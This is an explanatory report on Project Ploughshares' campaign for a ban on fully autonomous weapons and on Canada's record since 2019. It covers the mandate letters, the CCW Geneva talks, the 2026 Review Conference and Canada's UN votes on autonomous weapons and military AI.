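# Project Ploughshares and Canadian policy on autonomous weapons and military AI

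## What did Canada promise in 2019, and what did Project Ploughshares ask it to do?

Project Ploughshares is a Canadian peace research institute that argues for an international ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. In December 2019 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau instructed Canada's foreign minister to advance efforts toward such a ban. The institute has since pressed the Canadian government to act on that instruction and to set limits on the military's use of artificial intelligence (AI).

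The Canadian Council of Churches sponsors Project Ploughshares, a small institute in Waterloo, Ontario, affiliated with a college of the University of Waterloo. Its quarterly journal, *The Ploughshares Monitor* (2025), lists five staff and two research assistants, and acknowledges funding from churches, individual donors and a Vancouver foundation. Branka Marijan leads its research on military technology. According to the biography in her *Trust by Design?*, she is also a fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, and teaches at the University of Toronto. Ploughshares belongs to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch and other nongovernmental organizations launched in 2013, according to Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020).

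### What a ban would cover

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some weapons in service already come close to this. In *For Canada, the march of the killer robots* (Reevely, 2026), Leah West, a Carleton University professor and former Canadian Forces officer, cites ship defences that shoot down incoming fire and Ukrainian attack drones that switch to an automated mode near the target. She thinks such uses raise little controversy, because only combatants are in range or because the machine is carrying out a person's targeting decision.

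Ploughshares wants to prohibit a smaller class, fully autonomous weapons, usually understood as weapons without meaningful human control over the selection and attack of targets. Control is meaningful when a person understands the situation and truly decides on the use of force. Marijan's *How Canada can get up to speed on the ban* (Project Ploughshares, 2020) illustrates the lack of such control with a United States Navy test of networked AI systems. Machines chose the target, and the only human involved, a destroyer's commanding officer, just had to give the order to fire. Supporters of a ban do not accept that order as control.

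### Canada's position before 2019

States began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members meet in Geneva and decide by consensus. Canada argued there that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already dealt with the problem. Project Ploughshares' *Where does the world stand on killer robots?*, a report on one round of UN meetings, placed Canada among "a few countries" that took this view. The reasoning, as Marijan later summarized it, was that a weapon making its own decisions would be illegal anyway, so a ban would add nothing.

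Mines Action Canada, another group in the campaign, was more critical and called Canada's record "waffling". It said Canadian diplomats occasionally made statements on humanitarian law and on weapons reviews, the legal checks a state makes before it adopts a new weapon. As late as November 2019, a month before the foreign minister received his new instruction, the Government of Canada's *General exchange of views* (2019) described the CCW as the appropriate forum for the subject.

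Canadian researchers had already pressed for something stronger. In November 2017, *An Open Letter to the Prime Minister of Canada* asked Trudeau to take a lead against autonomous weapons. Ian Kerr, who held a research chair in ethics, law and technology at the University of Ottawa, wrote it with four leading AI researchers: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Doina Precup and Rich Sutton. Over 200 Canadian researchers signed it. They wanted Canada to become the twentieth country to back a ban, to announce this at the CCW meeting the following week, and to commit to concluding a new international agreement.

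The signatories mattered because some states had objected at the CCW that a prohibition would damage AI research in general. Erin Hunt of Mines Action Canada pointed out that AI researchers were now asking for one. In April 2018, Hannon, the head of Mines Action Canada, told a meeting of states that the experts were still waiting for a response to their letter (Hannon 2018).

### The instruction to the foreign minister

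The commitment first appears in the Liberal Party's 2019 election platform, *A Real Plan for the Middle Class*. The party promised to lead on the ethical use of new technology by "developing and supporting international protocols to ban" fully autonomous weapons. After the election, in a letter that the Office of the Prime Minister released on 13 December 2019, Trudeau instructed Foreign Minister François-Philippe Champagne to "advance international efforts to ban the development and use" of weapons he described as "fully autonomous".

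Champagne had received a mandate letter, which sets out what a prime minister expects a minister to do. Such a letter is not law and cannot appropriate money or oblige Parliament to pass anything. Trudeau told Champagne to deliver his priorities through "established legislative, regulatory and Cabinet processes", where colleagues could still block or weaken them. The sanctions are political, since a prime minister can demand progress or replace the minister. Trudeau began publishing the letters in 2015, so outsiders can also compare them with what ministers have done.

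Allen Sutherland, who worked on the mandate letters as a senior official in the Privy Council Office, wrote in Policy Options (2025) that a full set under Trudeau contained about 800 commitments. The government did not fulfil several of the best known, including ending boil-water advisories in Indigenous communities and introducing a new electoral system. A commitment in a mandate letter was therefore good evidence of what the government wanted the public to expect, but much weaker evidence of what it would do.

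Everyone who later judged Canada's conduct did so against this wording. "Advance international efforts" contains no deadline and no named forum. It is also softer than the platform's language about developing protocols, which are legal texts. A minister could claim to be advancing efforts by sending diplomats to meetings. But the phrase clearly sets a ban as the goal, so a voluntary code of conduct could at most be a step on the way. Ploughshares took the letter as a decision to support a ban. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition to which it belongs, was slower to credit Canada. Its *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2020), dated 11 March, lists thirty countries calling for a prohibition, and Canada is not among them.

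"Development and use" is the most demanding part of the commitment. A ban on use alone would let a military build such weapons and keep them ready, whereas a ban on development would also cover research programmes, including Canada's own. The government would therefore have needed the cooperation of the Department of National Defence (DND). Yet Trudeau told Champagne to work with the defence minister on peace operations, the Arctic and troop deployments, but named no partner for the weapons item. That item was fifth of six points under a heading about democracy, human rights, international law and press freedom.

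Trudeau did not define "fully autonomous". Project Ploughshares' first response to the letter, *Canada to support a ban on autonomous weapons*, stressed that the category was narrow, covering only weapons "that function without any human control". A year later Marijan wrote of systems with "no significant human control", a looser test that would cover more weapons. The Government of Canada gave its own interpretation in a 2024 submission to the United Nations, *Canada's views on Lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The submission treats a weapon as fully autonomous when "appropriate human involvement is absent", and holds that any such weapon already breaks humanitarian law.

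Under that last definition, fully autonomous weapons are unlawful, so Canada can oppose them and still doubt that a treaty is needed. It did both in the 2024 submission, saying it was unclear what gaps in existing law a new instrument would fill. In *Policy Brief on Canada’s Position on Autonomous Weapons*, the law professor Martin calls Canada's overall posture "studied ambiguity". He finds it understandable, but thinks Canada should now back a binding agreement.

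### What Ploughshares asked for

The institute initially gave the promise a qualified welcome. It asked Canada to state its view on human control, build support for a ban at home and abroad, stop claiming that existing law was sufficient, and look for other forums if talks at the CCW remained stalled. It expected resistance from DND, which "might feel constrained" by limits on new technology. Cesar Jaramillo, a colleague of Marijan's, went further in Project Ploughshares' *In a welcome shift, Canada makes banning killer robots a foreign policy* (2020). He compared the opportunity to the Ottawa Process, the Canadian-led negotiations of the 1990s that produced the treaty against landmines, and urged Canada to call for prompt negotiations or at least a timetable.

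Marijan's own article, published the same day in March 2020, began by noting that Champagne had set out Canada's foreign-policy priorities in Montreal on 21 February without mentioning autonomous weapons or any other disarmament issue. She wrote that the omission did not necessarily show a lack of intent, but did suggest that the subject needed more resources. A government record supports her caution. *Delivering on mandate letter priority* (2020), a Global Affairs Canada briefing note for the minister about this commitment, is dated 12 February, nine days before the speech. The ministry was therefore already dealing with the commitment, although it sent the note for information and did not ask for a decision.

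Marijan said a serious effort would require states at the CCW to adopt a negotiating mandate quickly, because without one they could talk indefinitely and never draft a treaty. Canada would also have to disagree with allies. Britain, France and Australia were more optimistic about the technology, and Australia rejected the phrase "human control" in favour of a "System of Control" running from a weapon's design to its use. She cited Ray Acheson of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, who feared that under this model rules of engagement and targeting directives would count as sufficient control even if nobody decided on the particular attack.

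Marijan therefore asked Canada to take a strong position in favour of a ban and spell out the level of human control it required. She wanted DND and the Canadian Armed Forces to support that position fully. The 2017 defence policy promised only "appropriate human involvement" in the use of lethal force, so she asked the government to work with legal specialists to explain what was appropriate and define any cases in which it thought human control unnecessary. She also asked it to write standards for military AI. Ottawa already had standards for AI in government services, covering fairness, bias and whether officials could explain a decision, but Marijan saw no equivalent for the armed forces. Because the CCW was so often deadlocked, she thought Canada and other supporters of a ban might have to pursue one outside it.

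Most of this list was preparatory work for the Canadian government to do at home before countries could negotiate in Geneva. The list is therefore a fair test of Canada's effort, since Canada could define its own terms even if Russia blocked a treaty at the CCW.

By the following winter Marijan had lost patience with Canada. In Project Ploughshares' *Canada's efforts on responsible AI must include ban on autonomous weapons*, published on 4 January 2021, she wrote that Canada had remained silent through a week of CCW sessions in September 2020 and had made no meaningful contribution to two virtual conferences that Germany hosted that year. She rejected the pandemic as an excuse because Germany had worked through it too. Meanwhile, Canada had worked hard on the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international body for the responsible use of AI. It had promoted the partnership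 with France despite initial American opposition and was then chairing its council.

Marijan argued that the two subjects could not be kept apart. Both raise the question of when a computer system should not be allowed to decide by itself, and she expected that whatever states accept as "human control" over weapons would carry over into commerce, public services and health care. She also argued that humanitarian law binds people, not algorithms, so if a commander can plausibly blame the system, nobody is held responsible for the attack and the idea of responsible AI fails.

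The first half of this claim is a prediction, for which Marijan offered little evidence. She and her critics disagree mainly about the second half. Leah West argues that people who allow a system to act autonomously remain responsible for what it does, just as they would for a strike they authorized on flimsy information, and she considers the existing laws of war adequate for holding them responsible. The Canadian government likewise says that commanders are accountable for all force used under their command, whether by a subordinate or a machine. But it also concedes that full autonomy would make responsibility "difficult to trace", which is close to Marijan's worry. All three want a human to be held responsible for an attack, but they disagree about whether that person can be reliably identified under existing law.

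### What became of the commitment

Eleven days after Marijan's article, Canada had a new foreign minister, Marc Garneau. The Office of the Prime Minister's *Minister of Foreign Affairs Supplementary Mandate Letter* (2021) gave him six priorities, most of them shaped by the pandemic and relations with the United States, and none about weapons. But Trudeau added that nothing in the letter replaced earlier commitments. He told Garneau to deliver on those of 2019, so the instruction to advance a ban still stood.

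The commitment disappeared at the end of 2021. The letter to Garneau's successor, Mélanie Joly, which the Office of the Prime Minister (2021) published on 16 December, does not mention autonomous weapons and has no clause carrying over the 2019 list. The letter is long and keeps several commitments that had appeared alongside this one, including the planned centre for democracy, the Magnitsky sanctions on human rights abusers and the programme on women, peace and security, so lack of room is an unlikely explanation. Trudeau gave no reason for the omission, and he did not renounce the goal.

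In January, Project Ploughshares' *Restoring Canada's Arms Control and Disarmament Credentials* (Jaramillo, West and colleagues, 2022) reported that the reference "was removed" and that the mandate had never been implemented. It renewed the call for a ban and also asked for an international conference in Canada, a clear national policy on military AI, and a panel of domestic experts to advise the foreign and defence ministries. That summer, Ploughshares' *No Canadian leadership on autonomous weapons* (2022) said more bluntly that the loss was "no matter" because nobody had carried out the instruction. It blamed a lack of consistent political will and speculated that the defence department was keener than the foreign ministry to keep its options open.

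Prime Minister Mark Carney did not restore the item. On 21 May 2025 he published a single letter to his whole cabinet, *Mandate Letter* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), which sets seven priorities, including strengthening the Canadian Armed Forces. It mentions AI as a source of new careers and a way to make government more productive, but does not mention autonomous weapons or disarmament. We can infer less from this omission than from the one in 2021, because Carney had dropped detailed instructions for every minister and asked them to propose their own goals. Sutherland, who helped prepare the letter, describes that as a deliberate break with Trudeau's long lists. Still, no published mandate letter since December 2021 has told a Canadian foreign minister to work for a ban.

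## Has Canada pushed for a treaty in the Geneva talks?

Canada is active in the Geneva talks but has not pushed for a treaty there. It has submitted papers on the risks of autonomous weapons and on how existing law applies to them, and in 2024 it accepted that a legally binding instrument was one possible response. It did not join the states that asked in 2025 to start negotiations. In a 2026 policy brief for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, Martin finds that Canada has avoided any concrete support for negotiating new binding obligations.

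### How the talks work

The CCW is a framework treaty whose specific rules are in five protocols, including one on incendiary weapons and one on blinding lasers. Many supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want a sixth. Since 2016 the detailed discussion has taken place in a Group of Governmental Experts, but only the CCW's parties can decide to open negotiations. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording allowed states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one to work on the same draft without having to say what it would become.

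Both the group and the parties decide by consensus, which in practice gives every state a veto, even over procedure. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules for the parties' annual meeting unless they restricted observers such as campaign groups, so the meeting went ahead only informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The next annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will. States will also often weaken a text in advance to avoid a veto.

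Defenders of the rule argue mainly from which countries take part in the talks. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), the American delegate praised the CCW for including "all of the key countries". Japan's ambassador likewise wanted rules that could win consensus among the convention's 128 parties. A treaty without the United States and Russia would not bind two of the countries most able to build these weapons.

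Negotiations can also start without consensus. Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out that Article 8 of the convention allows a written proposal for a new protocol. The UN Secretary-General then asks every party for its views, and if a majority (65 states) agrees, a negotiating conference follows. A majority could therefore begin talks over Russia's objections, although it could not make Russia join any resulting protocol.

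### What Canada has proposed

Canada continued to emphasize humanitarian law after the 2019 instruction to advance a ban. Martin singles out working papers on algorithmic bias and on a regulatory framework based on humanitarian law among Canada's later contributions to the expert group.

The Government of Canada explained its thinking on both subjects most fully in its 2024 submission to the United Nations. It called bias, whether intended or not, a primary concern, and said the problem arises when a weapon's autonomous functions are developed and programmed, before any commander uses it. Participants in a dialogue that Canada held with Indigenous and civil society partners had warned of harm to women and children in conflict zones, and of weapons that could deepen existing inequalities of power. This is a real objection to autonomous weapons, but it does not lead directly to a treaty, because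 a government worried about bias could also respond with better testing and stricter national reviews.

Canada proposed that states agree on some broad legal principles. Under these principles, weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law are prohibited, and those that can must keep an appropriate level of human involvement. States should update their military policies and doctrine to match, and voluntarily exchange information about their legal reviews of new weapons. The first two principles resemble the two-tier approach that most treaty supporters favour, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. However, Canada did not ask for negotiations to turn them into treaty obligations.

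In 2020, Ploughshares asked Canada to explain what "appropriate human involvement" meant. In its 2024 submission, Canada said the term covered both human judgment and human control, but it did not specify how much of either a weapon needs. It proposed that states work this out together as a next step.

A year later Canada came closer to the campaigners' language. In a working paper for the November 2025 meeting, Canada (2025) called for "meaningful human control where it is required to uphold those principles". The principles are the humanitarian rules on distinguishing civilians from combatants, proportionality and precautions in attack. The phrase "where it is required" leaves open the possibility that some attacks do not require such control. Canada praised the expert group's "incremental progress" and promised to keep working constructively. It had wanted to deliver the paper as a speech,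 but the meeting lasted only 31 minutes and there was no time.

Canada was more specific about other weapons in the same paper. It urged states to endorse a political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas and suggested discussing whether the CCW's rules on incendiary weapons were still adequate. It made no comparable request on autonomous weapons, even though 42 states had asked two months earlier to move to negotiations.

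Canada has taken a more prominent role where commitments are voluntary. It leads a working group on accountability under a non-binding political declaration on military AI that the United States developed. Fifty-four states had endorsed the declaration by the time of *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, a paper prepared to support the group's work. Canada evidently has officials who can lead on this subject, so a lack of expertise does not explain its reticence about a treaty.

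### The rolling text and its supporters

From 2024 the Netherlands chaired the expert group and turned its discussions into a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revised after each round of comments. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the March 2026 session, shows how slow this was. Delegates went through the draft box by box, and no part was final until the whole text was agreed. The chair had just restored "identify" alongside "select" and "engage" in the description of what an autonomous weapon does, because several delegations considered identifying a target and selecting it to be separate steps.

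Such details decide which weapons the rules would cover. At the final session in September, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the description depended on what a system could do, and that the group had declined to base it on what the system was designed to do. A state could not then exempt a weapon simply by saying it had built it for something else.

In Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), 42 countries said they were ready to begin negotiations within the CCW on the basis of the draft. They welcomed its two tiers and its central principle of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Canada was not among them, nor was it among the 44 states for which Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) resubmitted the statement in November.

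Sixteen of the original 42 signatories were members of NATO, half of the alliance. They included Germany, Italy, Norway and France, which Marijan had described in 2020 as one of the allies more optimistic about the technology. NATO membership was therefore evidently not what kept Canada from signing. But the United States and Britain had not signed either, and a government that gives particular weight to its relations with those two countries might see the choice differently from Norway or Portugal.

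The group had grown to 46 states by the end of 2025, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots. Another 26 joined in March 2026, many through a statement by the African Group, and four more joined in September, for a total of 76. Canada was not one of the first 46, and Martin, writing after the March session, was still urging it to support negotiations on the text. It is unconfirmed whether Canada was one of the four that joined in September.

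Canada was silent at the talks in September 2020, but in March 2026 it spoke at least five times and ranked about tenth among the 49 countries whose interventions Automated Decision Research recorded.

Seventy of the 76 states were parties to the CCW, more than the majority of 65 needed to call a conference under Article 8. They might not all have supported calling one, since they had asked for negotiations on the basis of a particular text, and Brazil was still aiming for consensus in its updated September statement.

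### The arguments for and against backing a treaty

Canada says it is cautious mainly because it doubts that existing law leaves gaps for a treaty to fill. It relies heavily on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review the legality of new weapons. On this view, if every state did these reviews conscientiously, a fully autonomous weapon would fail and never enter service.

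States do not agree on what existing law requires. Türkiye told the expert group in September 2026 that it was not a party to Additional Protocol I and would conduct reviews only according to its own obligations. It added that references to human control in the group's text created no new legal standard. Canada noted in 2024 that states interpret the requirement of predictability differently and had yet to agree on what human involvement means. A treaty could settle those questions, and the rolling text was the most developed attempt to do so. Canada's doubt about gaps in existing law was more reasonable in 2024, when the drafting had only begun, than it is now. Its November 2025 paper neither repeated nor withdrew that doubt.

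A second reason is that Canada has, since at least 2019, valued the CCW as a forum that can balance security needs with humanitarian concerns. In 2024 it asked the expert group to take account of a UN resolution that called the group the "central and unique forum" for the subject. It also said that wider geopolitical considerations belonged in the discussion. These statements fit the American and Japanese argument that rules are worth more when the major powers are included, but Canada did not make that argument explicitly or cite its alliances as a reason to hold back. Observers often assume that Canada is reluctant to break with Washington, which is plausible but inferred from Canada's conduct.

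Canada's position is also less hostile to a treaty than its absence from the joint statements might suggest. Türkiye, another NATO member, insisted that the group's work should never become a step towards a binding instrument, but Canada has said nothing similar. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) found that governments weigh many considerations they rarely voice in the talks, which can make the debate falsely look like a simple choice for or against a treaty.

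Martin accepts that ambiguity made sense while the talks were making no progress, when Canada could support a ban in principle, contribute papers and wait. He thinks it stopped making sense once a majority of the parties supported a text, especially as the group's mandate was to expire in November 2026 and many regarded that as the CCW's last chance. He argues that Canada would give up little by supporting the rolling text, which closely matches its stated aims of human control and compliance with humanitarian law, and that its earlier work on humanitarian treaties would help it shape the details. He also warns that armed forces have arguably already used weapons with very limited human supervision in Gaza, Libya and Ukraine.

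Martin's point about content is hard to rebut from Canada's own documents, because Canada has not identified any part of the rolling text that it opposes. His argument about what Canadian support would achieve is weaker, because Canada could add a respected voice and some drafting skill but could not remove another state's veto.

Marijan was less hopeful about the CCW in "The Machines Aren't Waiting", an article in the winter 2025 issue of Project Ploughshares' journal. She blamed the stalled talks on a lack of political will, but said they had built support for the two-tier approach. She thought few states would now prohibit what they see as the future of war, but she saw room for middle powers such as Canada to lead. In the same issue, she and her colleague Jessica West suggested that Europe and Canada could together promote workable rules, now that the old superpowers no longer provided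 leadership.

Project Ploughshares' *Submission on autonomous weapons systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* asks for a legally binding instrument, and under the two-tier approach a prohibition would be only one part of it. This request is more modest than the ban Ploughshares sought in 2020, and easier for Canada to accept because Canada's own 2024 principles have much the same structure. The change also reflects how much had happened without Canada. Brazil, Switzerland, Ireland and the Netherlands were already doing the work that Marijan had in mind for a middle power.

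### The 2026 Review Conference

The expert group finished its report early on 5 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreement as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, and France called it a solid foundation. Magnus Løvold, who covers the talks for Lex International's newsletter and clearly sympathizes with the treaty's supporters, considered the agreement heavily watered down.

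The parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the rolling text. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the count halfway through the conference. Supporting a binding instrument is a broader position than wanting to negotiate from the rolling text, which helps explain why the number exceeded 76. It is unconfirmed whether Canada was one of the 98.

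The majority then gave way step by step. By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording in diplomatic drafts. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, and Løvold reports that nobody seemed to know what one was. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the draft still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer specified that it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to those words too. An hour and a half later "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

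The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) called this a softened agreement to extend discussions for two more years. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel had weakened the agreement, and that it was still undecided whether any future measures would be legally binding. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) was somewhat more positive, but also reported that the United States and Russia were reluctant. Because the new talks also require consensus, either country can still stop them from producing a treaty.

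Løvold does not mention Canada in his account of the conference, either among the states that weakened the text or among those that defended it. The outcome partly supports Canada's caution, since Russia blocked even the word "negotiate" despite a large majority in favour, and one more signature would hardly have changed that. But it also shows the drawback of insisting on a forum that includes every major power. Løvold concludes that states serious about legal rules will have to pursue them elsewhere, as Marijan had suggested to Canada in 2020. To do so, Canada would have to change its view of the proper forum as well as its position on a treaty.

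## What do Canada's votes at the United Nations show?

Canada's votes at the United Nations show little about whether it wants a ban on autonomous weapons, because the General Assembly's three resolutions on these weapons from 2023 to 2025 did not call for one. Canada's votes on them are unconfirmed, but it probably voted yes each time, since the great majority of countries did and its speeches contain no objection. In 2025 Canada sponsored a resolution on military AI in general, but not the one on autonomous weapons.

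### How the Assembly votes

Every UN member state can vote on disarmament resolutions twice. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on drafts in the autumn, and the full General Assembly votes on them some weeks later. The second vote is mostly a formality. The Assembly approved all the committee's drafts in a single morning in December 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

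Vote totals change between the committee and the General Assembly, partly because some delegations miss one of the votes. The first resolution on autonomous weapons won 164 votes in committee in 2023 and 152 in the Assembly. The second, a year later, rose from 161 to 166 after five more countries, including Botswana and Grenada, voted yes, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. A difference of ten votes between years is therefore poor evidence that governments have changed their minds.

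Campaigners wanted the Assembly to take up autonomous weapons because no country has a veto there, as each does at the CCW. But Assembly resolutions do not bind states, so a country can vote for one on autonomous weapons and keep developing them. Computer Weekly explained in its coverage of the 2023 vote that only Security Council resolutions are binding, and that most others serve to build consensus.

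Any state can also request a separate vote on a single paragraph, and these votes are sometimes more informative than the final one. For example, the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) shows that Canada voted for two paragraphs of an Egyptian draft on nuclear proliferation in the Middle East, then abstained on the draft as a whole.

### What the resolutions asked for

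The table gives Assembly totals as votes in favour, against and abstaining, except where it specifies the committee.

| Resolution | Vote | Canada's part | What the Assembly asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241, autonomous weapons, 22 December 2023 | 152 in favour | Vote and sponsorship unconfirmed | A report by the Secretary-General |
| 79/62, autonomous weapons, 2 December 2024 | 166-3-15 | Not a sponsor; vote unconfirmed | Two days of informal talks in New York |
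| 80/57, autonomous weapons, 1 December 2025 | 164-6-7 | Not a sponsor; vote unconfirmed | Completion of the CCW expert group's draft, "with a view to future negotiations" |
| Autonomous weapons, evidently autumn 2026 | 163 in favour | Vote and sponsorship unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| 79/239, military AI, 24 December 2024 | 159-2-5 | Vote and sponsorship unconfirmed; Canada later described itself as supportive | A report by the Secretary-General |
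| 80/58, military AI, 2025 | 163-5-5 in committee | Sponsor; voted yes on at least nine separate paragraphs | Three days of informal talks in Geneva |
| AI in nuclear command and control, 2025 | 115-8-44 in committee | Vote and sponsorship unconfirmed | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons |

The 2023 resolution was only a first step toward the ban that the 2019 instruction was meant to advance. According to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023), the resolution commissioned a report on the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical issues. It also put the subject on the following year's agenda.

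In 2024 the Assembly ordered two days of consultations on that report, which took place in May 2025 with 96 states attending. They were meant to cover matters that the CCW's expert group had not discussed in detail, while supporting the group's work. Campaigners valued them because ethics and human rights get less attention in the CCW's Geneva talks. Russia's delegate dismissed the consultations as a repeat of well-known positions by a limited number of states, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025).

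Resolution 80/57 comes closest to the 2019 commitment because it mentions negotiations in its operative part, the numbered paragraphs in which the Assembly decides or requests something. But the wording is cautious. The draft, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), calls on the CCW's parties to "work towards completing" the elements of an instrument and sets no date for any later negotiations. The operative part does not specify that the instrument should be binding. The Assembly mentions a binding treaty only in the preamble, where it notes that the Secretary-General has called for one.

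The preamble had also become softer. In 2024 the Assembly noted the Secretary-General's calls to "urgently conclude" negotiations on a treaty, but in 2025 it noted only his calls to "commence" them. It also encouraged states to hold unspecified "further exchanges" instead of ordering another round of consultations in New York.

The preamble to 80/57 contains something like a prohibition, reaffirming that any weapon that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law must not be used. This principle restates existing law, and Canada has long accepted it. It covers only use, whereas the 2019 commitment also covered development.

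Stop Killer Robots was unhappy with both texts. In *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), the campaign blamed a few "highly-militarised states" for demanding changes that narrowed the resolution, but acknowledged that the main sponsors had taken care to write a text that supported the CCW's work. That caution probably helps explain why so many governments could vote for the resolution.

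A fourth resolution apparently followed in autumn 2026. The figure in the campaign's headline, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, matches none of the earlier votes on the subject, and resolution 80/57 had already placed the item on the Assembly's 2026 agenda. In November 2026 the CCW's parties agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument, so the large majority for "future negotiations" had not secured a mandate to negotiate.

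### What a yes vote would prove

If Canada voted yes on all three texts, its votes would show that it was willing to keep the subject on the UN's agenda and, by 2025, that it could accept a reference to future negotiations. They would not show that it wanted a treaty. Resolution 80/57 passed with 164 votes, but by the campaign's count only 98 states supported a legally binding instrument halfway through the Review Conference a year later. At least 66 of the countries that voted yes had therefore not taken that position, and Canada could easily be one of them.

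The votes on individual paragraphs would be a better test. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) shows that 14 countries in the Assembly abstained on the paragraph noting the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty, and 14 on the paragraph about completing the draft with a view to negotiations. Only seven abstained on the resolution as a whole. Some governments evidently accepted a resolution on autonomous weapons but were less comfortable with its references to a treaty. Whether Canada was among them is unconfirmed. Canada did not explain its vote individually in committee, although Britain spoke for a group of states that may have included it.

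Canada's absence from the list of sponsors is also limited evidence of its position on negotiations. Sponsoring a draft before the vote normally signals more commitment than voting yes. In 2024 Austria had 26 co-sponsors, including NATO members Belgium, Croatia and Norway. In 2025 it had 30, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and Belgium was the only NATO member among them. But Germany, France, Italy and Norway did not sponsor the 2025 resolution either, though all four had joined that September's joint statement in favour of negotiations, so a government could favour negotiations without sponsoring. Canada's absence from the joint statement is stronger evidence of its position.

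### What Canada supported more openly

The Government of Canada's *Statement by Canada* (2025) on conventional weapons, delivered in the First Committee on 23 October 2025, two weeks before the vote, includes three sentences on autonomous weapons. Canada said it was encouraged by the expert group's progress, appreciated the Dutch chair's leadership, and reaffirmed that all weapons must comply with humanitarian law. It did not call for a ban or for negotiations. Canada was much firmer about other weapons in the same speech, saying it was committed to eradicating anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions and backing a five-year plan for the Arms Trade Treaty. It also complained that procedural blockages had hindered progress across the CCW, but did not propose taking autonomous weapons to another forum.

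Canada was more forthcoming on military AI. In a separate *Statement by Canada* (2025) that October, it said it was "once again fully supportive" of the resolution South Korea and the Netherlands put forward. "Once again" implies that Canada also supported their 2024 text, although its recorded vote on that text is unconfirmed. Neither speech mentioned Austria's resolution on autonomous weapons.

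The two subjects overlap, but the South Korean and Dutch resolution is broader and less demanding. It covers every military use of AI, including software that never selects a target. It affirms that international law applies and arranges for states to exchange views. The Dutch delegate told the committee that the sponsors proposed a "gradual step by step approach" and did not "presume a fixed endpoint". A government that considers existing law adequate can easily support this, whereas resolution 80/57 refers to negotiations, which at least points towards new law.

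Supporting the resolution still carried some political meaning because the United States had changed sides. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States voted for the 2024 version but joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in voting against the 2025 one. The American delegation warned of a "global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under centralized control. Canada remained a sponsor and also voted for two paragraphs that only the United States opposed. According to Russia's delegate, those paragraphs assert that human rights law applies to military AI.

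In this vote, Canada was willing to differ publicly with the United States on a related subject. That complicates the common assumption that it avoids commitments on autonomous weapons to stay close to Washington. But the vote carried little risk, because the text was not binding and Britain, France, Germany and Japan also sponsored it. Backing a treaty that would restrict weapons the United States may want to build is a bigger step, so the vote does not rule out alliance politics as a reason for Canada's caution in Geneva.

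Canada's vote on the resolution about nuclear command and control would be more revealing. According to Klare, the resolution encourages states to explore together the dangers of using AI in these systems and calls on nuclear-armed states to take immediate steps to keep humans in ultimate control. Eight countries voted against it in committee and 44 abstained, so a yes would have set Canada apart from a sizeable group, unlike a yes on the autonomous weapons texts.

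### Canada's views beside those of Ploughshares

The 2023 resolution also prompted governments and outside organizations to send written views to the Secretary-General. The submissions from Canada and Project Ploughshares show their differences more clearly than any vote does. They largely agreed on the structure of the rules, but Ploughshares wanted a treaty, while Canada proposed shared principles and doubted that existing law left gaps for a treaty to fill.

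Canada could read Resolution 80/57 as an endorsement of the CCW, which it regards as the proper forum, and Ploughshares could read its phrase "future negotiations" as a step towards a treaty. A vote for the resolution therefore cannot settle their disagreement.

Ploughshares appears to have said little about how Canada votes in the UN General Assembly. It has mostly criticized Canada on matters where the country could have acted alone, whereas the Assembly resolutions would have passed without Canada's vote.

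## What has Ploughshares said about AI in the Canadian military?

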